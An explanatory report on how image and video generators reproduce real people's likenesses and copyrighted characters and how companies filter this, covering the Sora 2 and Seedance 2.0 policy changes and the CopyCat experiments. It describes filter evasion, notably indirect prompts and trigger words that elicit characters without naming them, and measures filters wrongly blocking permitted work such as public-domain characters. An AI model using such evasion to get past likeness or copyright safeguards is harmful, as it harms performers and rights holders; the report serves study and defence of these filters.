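# Preventing generative models from reproducing real people's likeness and protected characters

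## What is to be prevented and where a generator can be stopped

Image, video and music generators make new pictures, films or recordings from a written request, called a prompt. Developers train them on enormous collections of existing material, and the generators can reproduce what that material contains, including the faces and voices of real people and characters from films, comics and games. Users sometimes ask for a particular person or character, but a general prompt can also produce a famous face or costume.

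A person's likeness means the features others recognise them by, mainly face, body and voice. A protected character is a fictional character distinctive enough that copyright covers it separately from any single picture or film it appears in.

### How a generator learns what a name looks like

The best-known image generators are diffusion models trained on captioned pictures. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper whose method became Stable Diffusion, used LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Stable Diffusion 2.0 used 5 billion picture-caption pairs, according to *What the DAAM* (2022).

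For each pair, the training program compresses the picture into a shorter list of numbers, mixes in random noise of a randomly chosen strength, and hands the noisy version to a neural network together with the caption. The network guesses the noise. The program compares the guess with the noise it really added and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the next guess comes out closer. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) gives the quantity that training minimises as

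$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(c)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the compressed picture at noise level $t$, $c$ the caption, $\tau_\theta$ the encoder that turns the caption into numbers, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's guess. The formula is an average squared error over all the pictures, captions and noise levels in training.

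To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, feeds in a prompt in place of the caption, and removes some of the noise that the network estimates. It repeats this until the result is clean, and a decoder then turns that result into pixels. The prompt affects the picture through cross-attention. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) defines it, the image features take in a weighted mix of the words' numerical codes, with more weight on words that correlate more strongly with those features.

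The link between a name and a face follows from the training objective. Suppose a photograph obscured by noise has an actor's name in its caption. A network that uses the name to work out which face is under the noise makes a smaller error than one that ignores it, so training strengthens the connection. Training links a character's name to a costume in the same way. The objective treats names like any other words, so descriptions work too. If captions that mention Mario often also contain "plumber" and "videogame", those words become partly linked to his appearance. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that these two words alone consistently produced Nintendo's character, and that the best way to find such trigger words was to count which ones appeared beside a character's name in web captions. A request that names nobody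 but still leads the model to a person or character is an indirect prompt.

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer systems moving from diffusion to flow matching, a related method that also turns noise into pictures, and towards unified models that handle text and images together. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes one of these native multimodal models, in which the chat model generates images itself, can draw on all of its knowledge to do so, and accepts pictures as input. Video generators have to keep a face or costume consistent across many frames, and some, like OpenAI's Sora 2, also produce sound. For music generators, the likeness to protect is a person's voice.

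The name-to-appearance link survives these changes. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) further trained two open unified models, neither of which works like Stable Diffusion, on 600 portraits of invented people, each with an invented name. Given only a name, the models then drew faces whose eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories accurately matched the training portrait. The training changed only the language-model part of each system, so the association must be stored there. However, the training data was cleaner than data from the web, and matching four attributes is much less than reproducing a recognisable face.

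Some developers deliberately train models to link names to appearances. The captions in Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) have a separate field for named entities, including specific characters, brands and artworks. A software agent identifies these entities, and a caption enters the training set only if it agrees with what the agent found. Models still reproduce some named subjects better than others. *Unify-Agent* (2026) reports benchmark scores for the open models Z-Image and Qwen-Image of 49.6 and 52.5 on named celebrities, 52.7 and 56.3 on animation characters, and 77.3 and 68.8 on animals. Part of the reason is probably that viewers tolerate small errors in an animal more readily than in a face. A text prompt alone is even less likely to reproduce someone who appears in few captions, but that protection disappears once a user can upload a reference image for the generator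 to edit or imitate.

### A likeness and a character are different things to protect

Personality rights protect a person's likeness and belong to that person. In the United States the main form is the right of publicity, which most states recognise and which mostly concerns commercial use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) found large differences between the states. Illinois protects any attribute by which an ordinary viewer or listener would identify someone, while some states protect only particular groups, such as soldiers or the dead. A federal appeals court let the television presenter Vanna White sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig and long gown turning letters on a game-show set, although it used neither her name nor her face. In 27 states the right continues after death, for 20 years in Virginia and 100 in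 Indiana. Other countries base the right more on the person's dignity than on the commercial value of their likeness. German law has a general right of personality, and in 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google's automatic search suggestions could violate it, an early case of a machine's output infringing such a right.

Copyright protects characters, and the owner of the work, usually a studio or publisher, controls copies and adaptations. In many jurisdictions, courts consider whether the new picture is substantially similar to the protected character. In 2025 the US Copyright Office also addressed training. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* describes the Office's example of a model trained on a popular animated series and then deployed to make pictures of its characters. The Office does not regard that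 use as transformative, which weakens a defence of fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. The Office also explains that copyright can protect a photograph but not the identity of the person in it, so a replica of a face or voice alone does not infringe copyright.

Robert Downey Jr. plays Iron Man in the Marvel films. A generated photograph of him in a grey suit involves his likeness but no character. A drawing of Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* involves a character but no real person's face. A picture of Downey in the Iron Man armour with the visor up involves both, so the actor and the studio could each object to it. Permission from one might not cover the other's rights. For example, the studio could license the armour without having the right to use Downey's face in a toothpaste advertisement.

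Protecting both likenesses and characters takes more than one filter, because face matchers and character detectors miss different images. A face matcher compares face embeddings, lists of numbers computed so that pictures of the same person come out close together. It would find Downey in an ordinary suit or in the armour with the visor open, but would miss Iron Man with the visor down. An armour detector would catch the closed visor, and also a fan in a home-made costume, but would miss Downey in the ordinary suit. The permissions differ too. A studio can supply a list of its characters and expect the same rule to apply to every user. Every living person has a likeness, but most people are on no such list, and whether to allow a picture depends on who is asking, since people may want pictures of themselves.

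The division of ownership between a character and an actor's likeness long predates generative AI. In 1966 the heirs of Bela Lugosi, who had played Count Dracula for Universal Pictures, sued the studio over the use of his likeness. California's Supreme Court held in 1979 that his rights in it had ended with his death, and in 1985 the state passed a law that lets such rights survive. The count of Bram Stoker's 1897 novel is now in the public domain, so anyone may draw him, but that does not settle whether they may give him Lugosi's face.

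Much lies outside both kinds of protection. Copyright does not cover ideas or style, so others may use the look of a studio's films even where they may not use its characters. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* describes ChatGPT turning selfies into images very like Studio Ghibli frames. However, a model asked only for a style may reproduce protected parts of a particular work. The law also leaves wide room for news, parody and satire. New York's law on replicas of dead performers exempts parody, commentary, documentaries and biographical works, and California's publicity statute exempts news, public affairs and sports broadcasts. Some states' statutes don't address such uses and leave the matter to the courts. Companies can be stricter than copyright law requires, as OpenAI was when it designed its older image model DALL·E 3 to decline requests for the style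 of a living artist.

### Five places to stop one request

Suppose a user asks an image generator for an advertising photograph of Robert Downey Jr. as Iron Man, holding a bottle of mouthwash. There are five points at which someone could prevent the picture or keep it from spreading.

**Training data.** The developer chose the training pictures months before the request, and could have left out those of the actor and the armour, or kept them and removed the names from the captions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions filtering that reduces personal information in the training data, but does not specify how much remains. Heavy filtering does not by itself protect people or characters. Tencent discarded more than half of over 10 billion raw pictures, for reasons such as low resolution, watermarks and signs of AI generation, and then wrote characters' names into the captions of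 the rest. This control is also slow, because a complaint that arrives after training cannot change what the model has already learned.

**Model weights.** The developer can alter the finished model so that it no longer produces the actor or the armour, which researchers call concept erasure. The weights also matter in copyright law. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the Copyright Office reasoned that if a model can produce a near copy of a training picture without receiving that picture as input, the picture must exist in some form in the weights. Erasure does not help much, though, if the appearance comes from outside the model. The user may upload a photograph of Downey, or the system may look one up. *Unify-Agent*, for example, includes instructions for a model to search for reference images of a named character before it writes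 the image description.

Developers can no longer control how a model is used once they publish its weights. Tencent has published the weights of HunyuanImage 3.0, for example, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the checks a company might put around it. Users can also attach an adapter, a small file that teaches the model a new face or character.

**Prompt.** A company that runs the model on its own servers can check a request before generating an image. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model checks each request against OpenAI's policies and refuses those that break them, and a separate monitor examines the text and any uploaded pictures together. A prompt filter like this can easily spot both names in the mouthwash request. It can then refuse the request or rewrite it as "a man in red and gold armour", though the rewritten version may well be an indirect prompt for Iron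 Man.

**Output.** An output classifier inspects the finished picture, so the wording of the request matters little. OpenAI's monitor does this before the user sees anything. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes automatic checks on frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. A transcript records the words but not the speaker's voice, so it does little to catch an imitated voice. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes targeting imitations of living musicians at the prompt instead.

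**Publication.** When the user tries to post the picture, a platform can scan the upload, act on reports and take the picture down. OpenAI could do all of this in the Sora app, which it closed in April 2026, because the app was both a generator and a social feed. More often the picture appears on a site whose owner had no part in making it. The law is strongest at this point. The federal right that the U.S. Copyright Office proposed in 2024 would make people liable for distributing an unauthorised digital replica (a realistic computer-made imitation of a person), but not for creating one alone. If courts also hold developers responsible for what their users do, developers have a reason to act at the earlier points. Watermarks and provenance labels, such as the invisible SynthID marks and C2PA metadata that OpenAI attaches to its images, tell people where a picture came from but do not prevent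 anyone from making it.

### Misses and wrongful blocks

Any of these controls can fail in two ways. A miss is a forbidden picture that gets through. A wrongful block is the refusal of a picture the user was entitled to make, such as a cartoon mouse of the user's own invention or a portrait of a private person who resembles a film star. With faces, many wrongful blocks come from false matches, where the system mistakes one person for another. Most filters produce a score and block everything above a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces wrongful blocks but increases misses.

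What counts as an error depends on the company's rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that in 2025 OpenAI replaced its blanket restrictions on public figures with a right to opt out. Generating a harmless picture of a senator at a lectern was an error under the old rule, but now refusing to generate it is an error unless the senator has opted out. Error rates from companies with different rules are therefore hard to compare, even when both companies publish them.

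Published figures often count the unsafe images that filters miss but not the acceptable ones they wrongly block, and OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 is an example. OpenAI ran prompts written to produce forbidden images of all kinds, and its two models still showed an unsafe image for 1.09% and 1.41% of them. These rates make the filters look somewhat better than they are, because many of the prompts led to a safe picture and left nothing to block. With the better model, 77% did, and the model showed an unsafe image for about one in 21 of the rest. Rates were slightly worse than average, at 1.64% and 1.53%, in the category that includes compromising depictions of real people, but that category also contains religious satire and other miscellaneous content. No category is specific to copyrighted characters.

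In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2 on sexual content that used a real person's likeness, the output checks missed 1.6% of unsafe material and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless material. When forbidden requests are rare, even a small rate of wrongful blocks can affect far more users than the misses do. If 1% of a million requests were forbidden (an assumed share, since OpenAI gives no figure), the filter would miss 160 forbidden videos and block 23,760 harmless ones, so about seven in ten blocked videos would be harmless. The real proportion is probably lower, because the harmless examples in such a test tend to resemble the forbidden ones more than everyday requests do.

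## How Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0 changed their safeguards after launch

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with speech and sound, on 30 September 2025, along with an iPhone app where users posted their clips to a vertical feed like TikTok's. The app was invitation-only at first but reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). In the three weeks after launch, complaints from studios, families and actors led OpenAI to change how it handled fictional characters and dead public figures, and to tighten its filters for living performers. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, faced similar complaints when it launched its video model, Seedance 2.0, in February 2026.

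### People had to opt in, studios had to opt out

Sora 2 launched with opposite defaults for people and for characters. *OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes* describes how anyone who wanted to appear in videos had to record themselves in the app, turning their head in different directions and reading out a sequence of numbers. This was presumably meant to stop users from enrolling someone else with an old photograph or interview, which would not contain the right movements and numbers. The recording also gave the model the person's face and voice. OpenAI called the result a "cameo" and later renamed it a "character", though it was unrelated to fictional characters.

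The person who made a cameo decided who else could use it and could withdraw that permission at any time. OpenAI also let them see every video that used it, including other users' drafts, and delete or report any of them. They could set conditions on how they appeared, such as always wearing a fedora. Withdrawing permission stopped new videos but did not remove copies that people had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

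When Sora 2 launched, studios and publishers had to tell OpenAI if they did not want their characters used. Talent agencies and studios warned clients to opt out, Cartoon Brew reports, and lawyers expected copyright suits if the policy stayed the same. In the first days, users made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and Pikachu on a barbecue, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, objected that rights holders could not feasibly find every possible use of their material, Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) reports. That burden is heaviest for small owners such as self-published cartoonists, who may never hear that they need to opt out and don't have Disney's staff to send OpenAI a list of characters.

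How well the opt-in rule protected people depended on how famous they were. Sora could hardly have reproduced an ordinary person without a cameo or an uploaded photograph, even with every filter switched off. But it may well have learned the faces of well-known actors, because OpenAI trained it partly on publicly available material from the internet. The rule therefore protected actors only to the extent that the filters enforced it.

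### How OpenAI checked requests and videos

At launch, Sora blocked text prompts for public figures and all video uploads, and it restricted uploaded photographs of realistic people. A filter first checked the text and images in each prompt. OpenAI could still catch forbidden videos after they were generated, partly with a model trained to reason about its content rules from both images and text. Videos of consenting people went through additional classifiers for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. Videos for the public feed had to meet stricter thresholds.

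Users could report videos, profiles and comments. OpenAI used automatic detection and human reviewers to find patterns of misuse, and could then remove content or penalise accounts. Outside testers had attacked the safeguards, including those for likeness, and OpenAI used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, lists of blocked terms and classifier thresholds.

OpenAI published error rates for the output checks alone. It ran thousands of prompts designed to cause trouble through a version of Sora 2 that did not refuse requests, graded the resulting videos, and counted how many the checks judged correctly. The rates below follow from its figures:

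| Type of content | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Sexual, without a likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |

The self-harm row has the fewest misses and the most wrongful blocks, which indicates a cautious setting. The checks made fewer errors of both kinds on sexual content with a real person's likeness than on sexual content without one, so caution alone cannot explain that difference. The extra classifiers for real people may have helped, or the test videos may have been easier to judge.

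None of the six categories measures whether Sora recognised a celebrity or a protected character. A clip of a film star eating lunch or SpongeBob at the beach would count as harmless in all six, although OpenAI's rules could forbid both. The best public evidence on how Sora blocked celebrities and protected characters comes from the experiences of users, journalists and actors.

### The reversal on characters and the first wrongful blocks

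On 3 October, three days after Sora 2's launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced in *Sora update #1* that rights holders would get finer control over their characters, under a system closer to the opt-in rule for real people's likenesses. They could set conditions for a character's use or forbid it. Altman wrote that many rights holders were excited about this "interactive fan fiction", and he wanted to share revenue with those who allowed their characters to be used. He warned that some videos that should be blocked would get through.

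*After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt-out to opt-in* (2025), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, treats the reversal as part of a planned publicity campaign, in which a provocative policy earned OpenAI media coverage before the company dropped it. The timing fits that reading, but it also fits Altman's account that OpenAI discussed the question at length before launch and then learned from how people used the app.

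Whatever the motive, OpenAI almost certainly changed the filters, so the model could presumably still draw SpongeBob as well as before. Retraining a large video model in a few days is implausible, and Altman wrote about getting the company's "stack", its term for its layers of checks, to work well.

By 8 October users were complaining that they could hardly make anything without getting an error message. The app refused a 404 Media reporter's request for Dracula hanging out in Paris, citing possible "similarity to third-party content". It also refused Winnie-the-Pooh and Steamboat Willie, the version of Mickey Mouse from a 1928 film. All three characters are in the public domain in the United States, so the refusals were mistakes if the purpose was to respect copyright. These few examples do not show how common such mistakes were.

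Opt-in rules work poorly for public-domain characters, because nobody owns them and so nobody can give the required permission. The company has to keep a list of exceptions, which are hard to define. Anyone may use Winnie-the-Pooh as he appears in A. A. Milne's 1926 book, but copyright can still cover features that Disney's later films added. A classifier built to detect Disney's Pooh will probably give Milne's a high score too, so the easiest option for a company under pressure from Hollywood is to block both.

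OpenAI later said it would block well-known characters on Sora's public feed and take down existing videos that broke the rule, Michigan Public reports. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, had complained that infringing videos were spreading on Sora and across social media. OpenAI could quickly remove videos from its own feed but could not remove copies on other sites.

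### Dead public figures could not opt in

OpenAI's system card stated that Sora would not generate public figures from text, and it listed no exception for the dead. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* reports that users could still make videos of many dead celebrities and historical figures, including Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Because dead people cannot record a cameo, the consent check did not protect them, and unless OpenAI blocked them, neither did the filter meant to protect everyone who had not consented.

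Martin Luther King Jr. became the best-known case. Users made videos of him stealing from a grocery store, saying crude or racist things and, in one, making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. So did Zelda Williams, whose father, the actor Robin Williams, died in 2014. She objected that these videos reduced a person's legacy to something that only vaguely looked and sounded like them. Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, asked why developers did not show the care they would want for their own families.

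On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that OpenAI would pause Sora videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. The company acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that families should ultimately control the use of a likeness, according to the statement quoted in CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025). Other estates could ask OpenAI to exclude the people they represented.

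This created an opt-out for dead people's likenesses, two weeks after OpenAI started to abandon that approach for cartoon characters. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's site, points out that Sora still allowed videos of dead celebrities. An opt-out helps only where someone has the authority to use it and knows that it exists. King has an organised estate, but many other people in old newsreels have scattered heirs or none. Even where an estate exists, its owners may not be the relatives whom the videos distress.

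OpenAI had less legal reason to protect the likenesses of dead people than those of living people, because publicity rights survive death in only some states. In California, they last for 70 years after death. Kristelia García, who teaches intellectual property law at Georgetown, told NPR that a company might see "little legal downside" in waiting until someone complained. She described this as asking for forgiveness instead of permission.

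A complete block on King stops racist parodies, but it also stops a pupil's film about the Montgomery bus boycott. By OpenAI's own free-speech argument, people should be able to make that film. Judging how a video treats King would avoid this problem, but it is much harder than recognising his name or face, especially when a joke depends on history.

### Bryan Cranston and the limits of an opt-in rule

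King's case exposed a gap in how OpenAI applied its policy to the dead, but the policy also failed to protect Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, whom it plainly covered. Some Sora videos reproduced his face and voice without his permission during the first weeks. He took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October he, the union, OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reprints it.

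In it, OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards, and promised to respond quickly to complaints. Cranston thanked the company and hoped others would follow. The union's president, Sean Astin, called the outcome positive but wanted the protection written into law. All the parties backed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas. Days earlier, one of the agencies, United Talent Agency, had described the use of performers' likenesses without consent or payment as exploitation.

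The statement does not specify what OpenAI changed or how many videos had got through. Blocking Cranston's name is easy, but a user might prompt the model indirectly by describing the chemistry teacher he played. OpenAI's transcript checks covered only the words, so stronger safeguards for his voice would have needed another check, such as a comparison of the sound.

Cranston also had ways of getting attention that most actors lack. OpenAI promised everyone control over their own likeness and a quick response to complaints, but a less famous actor has to discover the video before complaining about it. Chaley Rose, who appeared in the series *Nashville*, found the technology "kind of cool" and "kind of scary", and told NPR that she would hate to have her image out there without her permission.

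### Looser rules for photographs, then closure

By March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed one of its original limits. According to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload photographs of friends and family and animate them after declaring that the people shown had consented. This check is weaker than the cameo recording, which required the person to be there, because someone who wants to make a cruel video of a classmate can falsely declare consent.

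OpenAI tried to make up for this with stricter limits on the content of videos made from photographs of people, and even stricter ones if the photograph showed a child or a young-looking person. These videos all carried a visible watermark when shared. At launch all Sora videos had carried one, but by March OpenAI promised it only for "many". People with cameos also gained a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

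Licensing was supposed to bring the larger change for characters. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters, including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella, for Sora users' short videos. Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End* reports that the agreement was to last three years and that Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) adds that the arrangement consisted entirely of stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licensing fee.

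Under the Disney licence, OpenAI's filters would have had to allow Cinderella while still blocking characters from studios that had not agreed, and presumably also some uses of Cinderella that Disney disliked. OpenAI never had to show that the filters could do this. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it would close Sora, and it also wound down the Disney partnership. According to Axios, no money had changed hands.

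OpenAI told the BBC that it wanted to focus on other areas, including robotics and software agents, according to City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset*. Sora's downloads had already fallen 45% by January. The tighter filters may have made the app less fun, but the novelty could just as well have worn off, and video models are expensive to run.

The Sora app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. Users could export their videos, so the closure did not remove clips from circulation. In *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, Field (2026) reports civil-society groups' complaint that people harmed by Sora videos still had no redress. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company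 plans to bring Sora back. Disney's licence ended with the old service, so a revived Sora would need a new agreement with Disney.

### Seedance 2.0 and the letters from Hollywood

On 11 February 2026, shortly after ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. He wrote that it had taken a two-line prompt. The clip spread quickly, and other users shared videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026).

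By 13 February, Disney had sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of using Disney characters both to train Seedance and to power it. ByteDance had reason to take the threat seriously. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the chatbot company Character.AI changed how it used Disney's characters after receiving such a letter in September 2025, and Google reportedly removed dozens of AI-generated videos after receiving one that December. Disney had also joined Universal in suing the image generator Midjourney. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures soon sent ByteDance letters of their own.

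*Hollywood Hits Back* reports that the performers' union SAG-AFTRA also objected, saying that the unauthorised use of its members' faces and voices undercut their ability to earn a living. On 16 February ByteDance promised stronger safeguards against the unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses. It had already said it had paused uploads of pictures of real people. That pause would not have prevented the Cruise and Pitt clip if Robinson made it from text alone, as his post suggests. As with Sora and Cranston, the model may not have needed a photograph to produce a famous face.

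The MPA thought the promise too vague. On 20 February it sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company, demanding "far more than general statements", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The association argued that infringement was a feature of the product rather than an accident, as Davies reports in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*. In early March, IP Helpdesk knew of no notable lawsuit over the model, according to its article *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026).

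ByteDance began a wider release of Seedance 2.0 in late March through CapCut, its video editor, which reportedly has more than 400 million monthly users. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that Seedance would not make videos from images or clips containing real faces, and that CapCut would block the unauthorised generation of copyrighted characters. Every video would carry visible and invisible watermarks, and ByteDance promised to monitor actively for infringement. Access went first to paying users in seven countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico but not the United States.

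These blocks were incomplete. The Next Web reports that testers could still obtain results that evoked a person or character without exactly reproducing them, though it gives no failure rate. Even lawyers find such videos hard to classify. A vaguely familiar superhero may be lawful, while a performer can sometimes object to an advertisement that never shows their face, as Vanna White did.

The safeguards may also have depended on which service a customer used. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* mentions the block on real faces and copyrighted characters in uploaded pictures specifically for CapCut. Customers could also use Seedance 2.0 through ByteDance's Dreamina website, its cloud services, or outside companies such as Higgsfield.ai. If the filter ran only in CapCut, rather than on ByteDance's servers for all requests, it would not cover these other services.

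Seedance 2.5 followed in the summer. On 12 August, PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reported a study in which the new version blocked attempts to use Hollywood's intellectual property, including attempts to generate new fights between Cruise and Pitt. This is progress, though ByteDance had more reason to test those two names than any others.

Five days later, the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding with ByteDance. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reports that the memorandum sets out a shared framework for protecting intellectual property in Seedance and Seedream, ByteDance's image model, and covers services including TikTok, TikTok's American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) links the agreement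 to further safeguards on the Seedance platform.

### What pressure changed, and how quickly

Both companies promised changes to their character filters within days. OpenAI announced its new policy three days after launch, and by the eighth day the app was blocking so broadly that it refused requests for Dracula. ByteDance promised changes five days after Robinson's post and brought the specific blocks to CapCut about six weeks after the post. The agreement with the MPA took six months. A company that runs its model on its own servers can evidently restrict it quickly, which weakens any claim that such filters were impractical before launch. Good filters take longer, and neither company published how often its filters for celebrities and characters failed.

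OpenAI and ByteDance also reached agreements with different parties. OpenAI settled its dispute over living performers with the performers, through their union and agents, and sought a licensing deal with one large studio. ByteDance signed a memorandum with the studios' association, with the stated aim of protecting intellectual property. SAG-AFTRA had condemned Seedance as strongly as the studios had, but the union is not a party to the memorandum. The filters that protect Spider-Man may also protect Cruise and Pitt, but the studios cannot negotiate for actors over the use of their faces unless the actors' contracts give them that right.

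ByteDance tightened its rules on uploaded photographs, while OpenAI loosened its own. ByteDance blocked every real face in CapCut. Its software only has to detect faces without identifying them, which avoids face-matching errors but also prevents users from animating pictures of themselves. OpenAI first relied on a recording that could confirm a person's participation, and later accepted a declaration from the uploader instead. Parents could then animate a family picture without asking each relative to make a cameo, but OpenAI had to take the uploader's word that everyone in it had agreed.

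## The CopyCat experiments on keeping characters out by changing the prompt

Researchers can measure how often character filters fail on models they run themselves. In 2024, a Princeton-led team (He and colleagues) did this with a set of tests called CopyCat. They studied how well a company can keep characters out by changing only the text that reaches the model, unlike researchers who work on concept erasure, who change the model's weights. The image models they used are now old, but later studies have reused their list of characters and their two scores.

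### Fifty characters and two scores

The list has 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries in the United States and abroad, among them Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. Most experiments used Playground v2.5, an image model with published weights. He and colleagues repeated the main experiments on three other open image models and on VideoFusion, a video model, and tried some prompts on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. They asked for each character by name and also with indirect prompts, either descriptions of about 60 words or short lists of keywords.

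The first score, DETECT, is the number of characters that a detector recognises in the results:

$$\text{DETECT} = \sum_{C} d(C, I_C)$$

Here $I_C$ is the picture the model made for character $C$, and $d$ is 1 if the detector finds the character in it and 0 otherwise. The detector was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about pictures. It had to determine whether the picture contained any copyrighted character and, if so, which one.

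A system that drew the same unrelated object for every request would get a perfect DETECT score, so the second score, CONS, measures whether the user still gets roughly what they wanted. Another model estimates the probability that each picture matches a short general label for the character, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and CONS is the average probability over all 50 characters. Prompts with the plain names scored about 0.75. When He and colleagues replaced three letters in each name at random, only one character appeared and CONS fell to 0.33, which gives a rough idea of a poor score.

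To check the detector, GPT-4V, six of the researchers labelled 200 pictures. GPT-4V agreed with the majority on 82.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65. The researchers' kappa with one another was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so some of the pictures were hard for anyone to judge. On 50 characters outside the original list, the detector's accuracy was 80% and kappa fell to 0.52.

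### Why removing the name is not enough

Playground produced about 30 of the 50 characters when given only their names, and still produced about 24 when given descriptions that left out the names. DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named a character but drew some of the same characters from descriptions, though He and colleagues give only examples and no failure rate.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested commercial systems that spring, using 20 descriptions each of six very famous characters, Mario and five superheroes. Five people judged the pictures. Between 86% and 100% of Midjourney's pictures resembled the character described, depending on the character. For DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT, the range was from 35% for Mario to 83% for Spider-Man. These rates are mostly higher than CopyCat's, probably in part because CopyCat's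 list includes less famous characters.

DALL·E 3 also used prompt rewriting, in which a language model turns the user's request into a new prompt for the image model. He and colleagues imitated this by giving GPT-4 an adapted copy of what they believed to be DALL·E's instructions, directing it to avoid the protected character and describe a specific different one in detail. The number of characters detected fell from 30 to 14. CONS rose from 0.75 to 0.80, probably because the rewritten prompts were more detailed.

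A rewritten prompt can still yield the character because the rewriter tries to keep what the user wanted. If it turns "Mario" into a video-game plumber, it has written an indirect prompt for him. The CopyCat experiments tested for this effect by counting how many of a character's five most closely associated caption words survived in each rewritten prompt. Failed rewrites contained 0.67 of these words on average, and successful ones 0.39. At least a third of the failed rewrites therefore contained none of the five words, so a company could not fix rewriting just by banning a short list of words for each character.

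### Telling the model what to avoid

A negative prompt is a second text that tells the model what to leave out. At every step of generation, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the request $c_+$ and once with the negative prompt $c_-$, and the program combines the two estimates:

$$\hat\epsilon = \omega\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_+) + (1-\omega)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_-)$$

He and colleagues set the guidance strength $\omega$ to 3 for Playground, so the program took three times the first estimate and subtracted twice the second. This pushes the picture towards the request and away from the negative prompt.

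The table gives the number of characters detected on Playground, averaged over three runs, with CONS in brackets.

| Negative prompt | User's prompt is the name | Prompt after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 (0.75) | 14.3 (0.80) |
| The words "copyrighted character" | 30.3 (0.74) | 17.3 (0.80) |
| The character's name | 23.7 (0.76) | 7.7 (0.81) |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 (0.72) | 4.3 (0.81) |

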